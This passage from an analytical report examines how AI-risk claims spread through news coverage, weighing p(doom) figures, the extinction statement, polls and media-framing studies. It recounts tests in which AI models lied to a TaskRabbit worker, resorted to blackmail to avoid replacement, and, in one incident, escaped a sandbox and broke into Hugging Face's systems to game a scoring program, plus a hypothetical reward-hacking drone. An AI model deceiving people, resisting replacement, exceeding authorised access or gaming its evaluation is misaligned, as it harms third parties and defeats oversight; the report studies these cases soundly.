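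Anyone who quotes him as giving a 25% chance of *extinction* is guessing at what he meant. The guess isn't unreasonable, because he was answering a question about doom. But he had just objected to that word and chosen others, and a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war would also be things going really, really badly.

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* credits Amodei with a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe". Both the range and the outcome differ from what he said in Washington, but they seem to come from a 2023 interview on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast. There he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and he included misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself. The cheat sheet represents that interview fairly accurately. Adding a date would make it more accurate, since a reader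 in 2026 may take the range for his current view.

### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

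The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. It explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute had published a longer letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. People who feared AI but opposed a pause could not sensibly sign that letter.

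The extinction statement avoids that difficulty by leaving nearly everything open. People can sign it whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, and whether they want a few more research grants or a worldwide ban. It leaves out how AI would kill us. The word "alongside" puts AI on the same list as nuclear war but doesn't mean that it is as dangerous. The statement is a good boundary object, in Star and Griesemer's terms, because rival companies and their critics can all sign it.

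The signatures on the extinction statement show that many people who know the technology well consider extinction a risk worth serious effort. This refutes the claim that no serious scientist believes it. The signatures don't show support for a particular remedy, and the heads of three leading AI companies continued developing AI after signing.

Agreement among the public is harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares cite two polls that used the Center's exact sentence. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed. In a 2024 survey by Harvard's undergraduate student association, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.

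Chance alone can't explain the gap between the voters and the Harvard students, because even with perfectly random samples the margins of error would be about three points for the voters and six for the students. But the two groups differed in age, education and presumably politics, they answered about a year apart, and neither poll tested what people knew about the argument. The polls therefore don't show that educated people recognize the statement as misleading, or that Harvard students have too much to gain from AI to worry about it.

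People can also read the sentence in different ways. A voter may take it to ask whether we should try to prevent extinction, and the obvious answer is yes. A student may notice "global priority" and ask whether AI belongs beside nuclear weapons. The two could hold the same view of the danger and still answer differently. A pollster could learn more by asking how much money governments should move from pandemic preparedness to AI safety, because people would have to give something up.

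Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the 51% who gave it at least a 10% chance, because a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something nearer.

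### Are the numbers worth having?

A good argument for giving probabilities of doom is that words hide disagreement even more than numbers do. Two experts can both call AI "a serious risk" when one means 1% and the other means 50%. The survey figures also disproved the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. And Grace points out that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well state those guesses openly.

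Some forecasts can also be checked, though a correct forecast of extinction cannot, because no one would survive to score it. According to *Bloomberg* on Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and practised forecasters for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. One of its questions defines catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population. A forecaster's good record on next year's events is some reason to trust their predictions about later ones, but not a strong one when the later event is unprecedented.

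The main objection is that a percentage looks like a measurement. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton says that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are consistent, because a guess can be reasonable even when no method exists for calculating the number, but the first is much better suited to a headline.

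The objection is a reason to report the spread of answers along with the median, but not a reason to stop asking for estimates. These figures are good evidence of what people believe and how far they disagree, but poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Anyone who uses them to weigh a policy should check whether the policy still makes sense if the risk is 1% and if it is 30%.

There is also a risk that language models will produce new estimates by repeating published ones. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, which simple copying wouldn't predict, but Kauk thinks the answers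 mostly echo what people have written, including the published polls. Newer models' answers are also closer together than those of older models. A student who puts the question to five chatbots will probably get five answers near 10%, and could easily take this as a sign that the experts agree.

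## How test results became news stories

People who distrust guesses about the future, such as a probability of doom, often ask for evidence of something that has already happened, and reports of AI tests seem to provide it. Four of these reports are now repeated as short phrases: the drone that killed its operator, the chatbot that hired a human and lied to get past a security check, the AI that blackmailed an engineer, and the agents that went rogue. The drone test never took place, but readers can check the other three stories against documents by people who ran or investigated the tests.

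### The rogue drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a two-day Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on the future of air combat. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the society's write-up of the event, reports his description of "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. In his account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals were getting in the way. Hamilton added that when the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower instead. Willison (2023), a software developer, copied the key passage onto his blog.

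Trade and general news sites repeated the story within days. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* called it a "test". The society had already made the comparison to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. According to *AI’ll be back* (2023), a blog post of 2 June, the society's subheading was "AI – is Skynet here already?"

By then the Air Force had denied the story. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation.

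The retellings therefore left out the most important qualification, that none of this had happened. The society's report had already omitted it by calling the story a simulated test, so even a reporter who copied the report faithfully repeated something false. Fleck expected qualifications to disappear between specialists and the public, but this one was missing from the specialist's own talk. A call to the Air Force before publication would probably have caught the mistake.

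The correction came quickly, and the society added it to its page. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the correction in full, but under a title it contradicts. A later magazine article, which survives as Lifeboat Foundation's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, is more careful and says that Hamilton "seemed to describe" a simulation. These examples show that the correction reached some writers, but they do not show how many people saw only the headline.

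The story is based on a real technical idea called *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it could score by hitting targets along the course, so it kept hitting the same targets and never finished.

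An example with invented numbers shows how the drone's reward could go wrong. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on four of the ten sites. The trainers then try to fix the problem by taking away 50 points if the drone harms the operator.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
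| Obeys the operator | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the communications tower | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes attacking the operator a bad choice, but attacking the tower would still bypass her. Designers who penalise bad actions one at a time have to anticipate all of them.

The story is also incomplete, because the drone gains from silencing the operator only if it is allowed to fire without hearing from her. If it needs her approval before each shot, killing her prevents it from scoring. Hamilton's outcome is therefore plausible for a badly designed weapon, but it doesn't follow for every drone with a points system. His story is as legitimate an argument as Omohundro's chess robot, but it was a mistake to present it as a test result.

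### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a report on the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested early versions for dangerous abilities such as gaining resources and making copies of themselves. One test involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

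Boing Boing (2023) reprinted OpenAI's account of an exchange between a model and a TaskRabbit worker. The worker asked the model, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

In the version that circulated, GPT-4 hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely denied being a robot. That version is right about the lie but leaves out how much help the model had. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands. The log from the Alignment Research Center includes the job advertisement, which offered $20 to anyone who opened an account with 2Captcha, a company that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and sent back the login details.

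The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reconstructed the episode later in 2023 from the evaluators' documents. People had suggested TaskRabbit to the model, and later had to remind it that it could have a human solve the puzzle. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a hostile blog post that draws on Mitchell's work, adds that the evaluators supplied the details of a debit card with $250 on it.

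OpenAI's short description mentioned the prompt to reason out loud but not the rest of this help, so much of the simplification happened before journalists reported the story. The system card did include the evaluators' overall finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help. People who repeat the anecdote rarely mention that finding, though it changes what the anecdote is evidence of.

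People who defend the story correctly point out that nobody told the model to lie. The researcher asked it to think aloud but did not tell it what to conclude. The test is therefore fair evidence that a language model in 2023 could deceive someone when deception helped with its task, but poor evidence that a model could devise and run such a scheme on its own, which is what "hired a human" suggests.

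Retellings have both overstated and understated the model's agency. The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot lied "to protect itself", which implies a survival instinct, though nothing threatened it. Futurism wrote that the model "was prompted that it 'should not reveal that I am a robot'". That line came from the model's own reasoning, so the article attributes to the testers the one thing the model did without being told.

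People still repeat the anecdote despite Mitchell's correction. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a post on the same blog as the attack on the evaluators, quotes a book that calls the episode "maybe most frightening" of the behaviours OpenAI had found. The blogger, who has no background in journalism, wondered how a program that could not handle a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anybody, and so found Mitchell's analysis and then the log, which is only six pages long. The question required no knowledge of machine learning, so the people who repeated the story cannot claim that the subject was too technical.

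### The blackmail test

In May 2025 the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 described a test set in an invented company. The model worked there as an assistant and had access to emails indicating that an engineer was going to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Willison quotes the finding on his blog that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer". In one version of the test, where the replacement would share the model's values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The testers had deliberately left it only two options, to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

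The following month Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies. The blackmail target was now an executive, and Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs. Models from every developer sometimes behaved harmfully when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour outside tests.

Early press coverage was more accurate than the story's reputation suggests. Fortune (2025) wrote in its summary that the model had turned to blackmail "in a fictional test". The article's first sentence says that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", which sounds like a general habit, but the next sentence explains that the scenario was fictional, so anyone who read that far would have had a fair idea of what had happened.

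The Jerusalem Post later made a less obvious error with the number. It reported blackmail and other misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios", while making clear that the company and the executive were not real. But Anthropic had run one blackmail scenario 100 times with each model. A 96% blackmail rate is important evidence about how a model behaves in that scenario, but it doesn't show that the model would resort to blackmail in 96% of different scenarios.

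The sentence "An AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down" can be repeated without an accompanying article. It leaves out that the engineer did not exist and that the testers had closed off the alternatives. It is a distortion because it describes a crime against a real person. Adding "in a test" makes it a reasonable simplification, though it still omits how artificial the choice was.

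Sceptics have their own short explanation, that the model was "told to do it" or was merely playing a part. As The Decoder reported, nobody prompted the model to act maliciously. The claim about playing a part is harder to settle. Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written about its situation. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If it were only going along with an obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was probably in a test. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour, so the result counts against the role-playing explanation without ruling it out.

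Anthropic had published the test conditions from the beginning, so nobody had to issue a correction. Anyone who left them out could easily have checked the source.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used a set of exercises called ExploitGym and switched off some of the usual safeguards. Without being told to by a human, the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

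*Scientific American* published Cameron (2026), *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident. International Business Times Australia ran a similar headline, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox*. Both headlines wrongly attribute the word "rogue" to the company. OpenAI (2026) described the models in its 21 July announcement as "hyperfocused" on a solution and willing to go to "extreme lengths" for "a rather narrow testing goal", and called their actions "misaligned" in a longer account on 26 August. Neither text contains "rogue" or "escaped".

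Experts disagreed straight away about whether OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026) asked two of them in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in a limited sense. He said the behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, but that this didn't mean the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

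Evidence published five weeks later favours Hobbhahn. OpenAI had invited investigators from Redwood Research and from METR, a research group that grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in one target program. Many agents recognised that they were going beyond this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

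"It was asked to do something, and it did it" is therefore a poor summary. "Rogue" is a fair word for agents that knowingly acted outside their instructions, but it misleads if it suggests hatred or rebellion, as it does to people who associate AI with film robots. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the word but put it in quotation marks (The Indian Express, *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?*, 2026).

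"Escaped" needs similar care because "an AI escaped" can mean two things. The agents did leave the environment meant to contain them, so Stokel-Walker's "escaped a test environment" is accurate, as is "breaking out of their testing environments" in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But people who worry about AI also use "escape" for something worse, a model that copies itself to computers its developers don't control. OpenAI's account instead describes agents that reached into other companies' systems while OpenAI was still running them, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July.

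The early reports understated the scale of the attack. Cameron and Stokel-Walker described a single agent, and The Indian Express described two, apparently because OpenAI had mentioned two models. But one model can run as many agents at once, each working on its own task. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on their shared message board when the attack began quickly took part. OpenAI adds that some agents refused, and that one called the attack "clearly unethical".

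The accounts also differ on motive. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) followed OpenAI's first account, in which the agent was trying to get the "answer sheet". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had an answer they could submit, but believed the program would reject it because they had not obtained it in the approved way. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% seemed to be mainly seeking information about the scoring, and about 30% solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions as a primary motive.

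The difference is smaller than it looks, because most of the 100 agents had both motives and the investigators thought the two were often hard to separate. The phrase "to cheat on a test" is accurate for either motive. The agents also misunderstood the test. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The least accurate retelling was one of the calmest. On 29 July Fortune (2026) ran the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. The reporter relied on an analysis by Hugging Face, whose employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even if that is true, the agents could still have known what they were doing. Many of them discussed at length how to cheat, and some wrote that the attack was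 unauthorised. Readers who had learned from the drone story to prefer the calmer version would have been misled.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, and could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though it redacted nothing else they considered important to their conclusions. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents in the attack too charitably. They also had no time to check the figures on motive carefully, so those figures are less reliable than the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

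Semafor's item is only two paragraphs long, but it includes the theory. One sentence explains that researchers have warned for decades that powerful AI would seek useful capabilities, in this case internet access, and would exploit flaws in how people reward it. These ideas are called instrumental convergence and reward hacking, and Semafor applies them correctly to a new case. The item shows that a journalist can include the argument as well as the drama in very little space.

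### What four famous episodes can establish

These episodes are well known because they make good stories, while dull tests that reporters described accurately never became famous. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often journalists misreport AI tests. That would require picking test reports at random and comparing each with the articles about it, whereas most studies of news coverage count words across thousands of articles.

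The Hugging Face incident is enough to show that the more dramatic version of an AI story is not always the less accurate one. Distortion can also begin before journalists report a story. An Air Force colonel left out important conditions in the drone story, and OpenAI did so in the TaskRabbit story.

A correction may spread further when it is a short phrase. The Air Force's denial spread quickly, perhaps because "it never happened" is as easy to repeat as the original story. Mitchell's correction is harder to pass on because it takes several sentences and ends with the awkward conclusion that the model did lie. These two cases are only weak evidence, particularly as the Air Force has a press office and Mitchell was writing on her own.

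## What studies of news coverage show

Most news articles about AI don't mention human extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to list the harms each article reported. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk, a category that included loss of control and misaligned AI. Those articles made up less than 3% of the full collection. Half of the articles that reported harm covered what the researchers call societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal risks, such as invasions of privacy.

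The 7.24% figure is rough. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on a test sample. The model found at least 70% of the cases in each category they kept, but in some of those categories fewer than two-thirds of its labels were right.

Long-term risk was also an uncommon subject on Swedish opinion pages. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, but only 74 were mainly about it. Risk was not part of the main argument in 32 of these. Another 31 were about concrete, near-term risks, such as racial bias in police face recognition, and 11 were about hypothetical or existential risks. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces and politicians wrote 14, so Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the debate. No politician or campaign group wrote about long-term risk.

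None of the computer scientists did either. This is weak evidence that people who know the technology aren't worried, because a few professors who like writing for newspapers can change the result of such a small study. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, had co-written two of the 74 pieces, including one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so her colleagues classified both.

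### More warnings after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They took 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, and picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

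A program then labelled the *frames* in each sentence, which are types of situation with roles that people or things can fill. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" signals a frame with a speaker (the artists) and a topic (using the images). Researchers can use frames to count warnings about AI separately from, for example, descriptions of AI as a tool.

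The number of articles rose about sixfold, from 132 a month to 842. The paper's abstract says "tenfold", which doesn't match these figures but is probably what most people will quote. Even sixfold may be too high, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings tripled as a share of all frames. Two of the researchers also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and noted whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. One judged AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

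Much of this increase was about fraud, abuse and cheating in school exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This is perhaps the closest any of these studies comes to measuring shallow repetition, since a writer can mention "the dangers of AI" without having a particular danger in mind. However, the researchers looked only at sentences that named AI, and the next sentence may have explained the danger.

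The term "AGI" appeared in about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods, but AI coverage grew so much that the number of articles using the term rose from 15 to 100. Someone who read the news in general was over six times as likely to come across it. A phrase can therefore seem much more common even when its share of AI coverage hasn't changed.

Language that makes AI sound human fell from 3.22% of sentences to 2.33%, though the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. More than a fifth of the earlier ones came from celebrity stories of the type "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70". The two readers often disagreed about how human the language was, because the one with a background in computer science tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw machines described as people. Counts of misleading phrases therefore depend partly on the training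 of the researchers who make them.

### What different outlets worry about

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers six countries in more detail than the 27-country study by Allaham's team. Both studies use the same news database and cover the same period, so they aren't independent evidence. GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven categories, and its choices agreed well with the researchers' on a test sample of 300 harms.

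The countries differed a good deal. Economic, social and environmental harms came up in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, came up most in Australia (38.6%) and least in the United States (31.1%). Failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems themselves came up in about a fifth of the articles in Israel and the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. This category covers extinction but also chatbots that users can easily trick, so the figure doesn't show how often extinction came up.

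The researchers also compared US outlets by their politics, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among articles that reported harms, 36.1% of those in right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% of those in left-wing outlets.

Right-wing and left-wing outlets worried about different victims of AI bias. Those on the right complained that chatbots favoured the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Those on the left reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a face-recognition program picked her out. Two Americans can therefore agree that "AI is biased" while each has in mind a bias that the other doesn't believe exists. This is close to what Moscovici would have expected, because each side connected AI to an argument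 it was already having.

The categories can hide similar differences in other areas. Under system failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-wing outlets about machines that might wipe out humanity. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-wing outlets' articles on harms and 6.8% of left-wing outlets'. Given how unreliable the classifier is, that gap is too small to show that fear of extinction is a right-wing cause. The sample of American right-wing articles was also small, at around 460. Both studies mostly miss paywalled newspapers because the researchers' software couldn't access them.

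### How a phrase gets into an article

Reporters can take a phrase from someone they quote, a company's announcement or another outlet. The studies provide some evidence on all three, and the most evidence on quotation.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that, in sentences about AI, frames in which someone says something rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of the total after ChatGPT's launch. Frames that name a leader, such as a chief executive or a minister, rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. They take this as a sign that reporters were quoting experts and powerful people more often. That is plausible, but they didn't check who was speaking, and in some of the sentences from after the launch the speaker was a chatbot.

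A few people may supply a large share of the quotations. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and others of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. A few reporters also write many of the articles. In another study they cite, by Nguyen and Hekman, one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years. If one of those scholars or a reporter that prolific adopts a phrase, many readers will see it. The repetition isn't necessarily shallow, since a reporter who covers one field for years has the best chance of acquiring interactional expertise.

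*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best evidence on how sources affect an article. It covers 208 articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company and only eight cited an activist. The study also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion. University scientists often did, because they were developing it.

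| Whom the article cited | Number of articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, so the sources don't necessarily set the tone. A reporter who covers a product launch will call the company, and one who covers a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Reporters can also disagree with their sources. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times and 7% in The Wall Street Journal were still mainly negative because the journalists had added their own criticism.

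The grandest promises, such as the claim that AI will change the world, usually took up only a sentence or two and were attributed to people in the industry who were developing the product. So the hype in these newspapers came mostly from sources. A reporter who quotes a promise to question it still helps spread its wording.

Outlets also repeat each other. One sentence in Ryazanov and colleagues' collection begins "The New York Times reported Google CEO Sundar Pichai issued a 'code red'". The New York Times wasn't among their 18 sites, so another outlet was repeating its report. A writer at that outlet could easily check that the Times used the phrase "code red", but would have to ask someone at Google what it meant there.

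None of these studies measured how often this copying happens. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 of the 15,539 articles they first retrieved because they were complete or near duplicates. That figure is not a good measure of copying, because they ran three overlapping searches on each site and many of the duplicates were probably the same article found twice.

Some loose language comes from scientists. "Machine learning" and "pattern recognition" are technical terms that already describe a program as if it had a mind, and they make it sound even more human when a newspaper uses them without explanation. Ryazanov and colleagues, citing Cheng and others, write that news reports make AI sound more human than research papers do, but that much of this language arguably comes from the papers and from companies' press releases.

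### Hype, alarm or caution

Vicsek and colleagues found little hype about AI in the three newspapers they studied, although critics often accuse journalists of it. Articles that stressed benefits outnumbered those that stressed drawbacks, by 46% to 37%, but more than half mentioned things that AI could not do well. More articles expressed disappointment with AI than made grand promises about it, and most did neither. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, usually when someone was criticising the ideas as unrealistic.

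João Magalhães and Rik Smit also think that the charge of hype is too simple. They studied The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's press release about their article, all three newspapers treated the arrival of AI as inevitable but its results as uncertain, and commonly compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance".

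Differences in timing and choice of outlets explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the growing alarm that Ryazanov and colleagues found. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues read closely appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT came out. Interest in AI was low at the time. The three newspapers had published fewer articles about it since 2019, and the number rose sharply only in 2023. They are also subscription newspapers, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues chose free sites with huge audiences, such as the Daily Mail.

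The researchers also use the same words for different things. "Caution" can mean doubting that AI works as well as its makers claim, as in an article that mocks a clumsy chatbot, or fearing that it will work too well, as in one that predicts the end of the world. Vicsek and colleagues mostly found the first kind. Ryazanov and colleagues call the later coverage "more cautious" because it contained more warnings of harm.

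"Hype" has a similar problem because its definition varies. Vicsek and colleagues define it as requiring extremely positive expectations and growing coverage, so a prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone would not count, however exaggerated. They note that another scholar calls such predictions "doomsday hype", and they suspect that this kind of hype grew after ChatGPT. A critic who says the media hype AI and a campaigner who denies it could both be right by their own definitions.

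| Study | Texts | Period | Who classified them | How often the largest dangers came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students | Threat to humanity in a few articles |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles on 18 free sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | A program and two of the researchers | "AGI" in about 1.9% |
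| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles that reported harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o | Existential risk in 7.24% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | 2000 to October 2023 | Three of the researchers | Long-term risk in 15% |

The percentages in the last column don't form a trend, because each study counted something different in a different kind of text. The Swedish figure is the highest partly because people write opinion pieces when they are worried or annoyed.

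None of these studies includes articles published after October 2024, so their figures leave out coverage of the blackmail test, the attack on Hugging Face and the extinction warnings of September 2026. The share of coverage that mentions existential risk is probably higher now, but measuring the increase would require a new count.

### Why people in the field use frames

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) tried to find out why people find a phrase useful, which word counts alone don't explain, by combining counts with interviews. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. A program gave each word a position in a mathematical space, placing words that people use in similar ways close together, and then looked for clusters. The researchers treated the clusters as topics and asked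 AI professionals for their views on them, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

They use "frame" more broadly than Ryazanov and colleagues do, to mean a way of interpreting AI that people share. In their account, people argue over frames in three debates:

- *Method* is about how AI comes to have its abilities. At one extreme, experts design them from the top down, and at the other, they emerge from the bottom up as developers add computing power.
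- *Mind* is about what an AI system is, from an ordinary tool to something like a person.
- *Morality* is about how people should use AI, and especially whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

This helps to sort short phrases. "Stochastic parrot" belongs mainly to the debate about mind, and "pause AI" to the debate about morality. People often use a phrase from one debate to settle another, as when someone says we don't need to slow down because a language model is only a parrot.

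Anthis and colleagues also identify four difficulties that lead AI professionals to rely on frames: keeping up with large amounts of new information; talking about AI with colleagues, friends and family; deciding who is responsible for its effects on society; and weighing competing goals. The first two apply to almost anybody, which suggests that people in the field need short descriptions of AI for much the same reasons as everyone else.

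The interviews are better evidence of how such people think than of how common their views are. Anthis recruited participants from the guest lists of LinkedIn events about AI, which probably favours people who enjoy talking about AI. He also coded the interviews alone. The text collection covers far more than AI risk, since the search terms included "big data" and "autonomous vehicle".

### What the counts cannot settle

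These counts show which words and subjects circulate, but not what the writers understood. Researchers could learn more about writers' understanding by counting how often articles that give somebody's p(doom) also give the outcome and date it refers to and the assumptions behind it, and by comparing specialist reporters with general ones. Even then, a condition might be missing only because an editor cut it.

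Interviews could show whether journalists understand the technical phrases they use and where they got them. Anthis and colleagues interviewed managers, data scientists, a salesperson and a diplomat, but no journalists. An interviewer could show reporters a sentence from their own work and ask them to explain it and recall where they got the wording. If Collins and Evans are right, reporters who got the phrase in conversation with a researcher should explain it better than those who found it in another newspaper. The interviewer should also talk to the editors who write the headlines, because many readers read only the headline.

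## What lawmakers say and what they have been told

Lawmakers sometimes have to write a phrase into law clearly enough for a court to apply it, while journalists can use the same phrase without defining it. Lawmakers also do much of their talking in public, so hearing transcripts record both what they said about AI and what witnesses told them. Private briefings leave less of a record, though a few people who give them have published accounts.

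### Six Senate hearings

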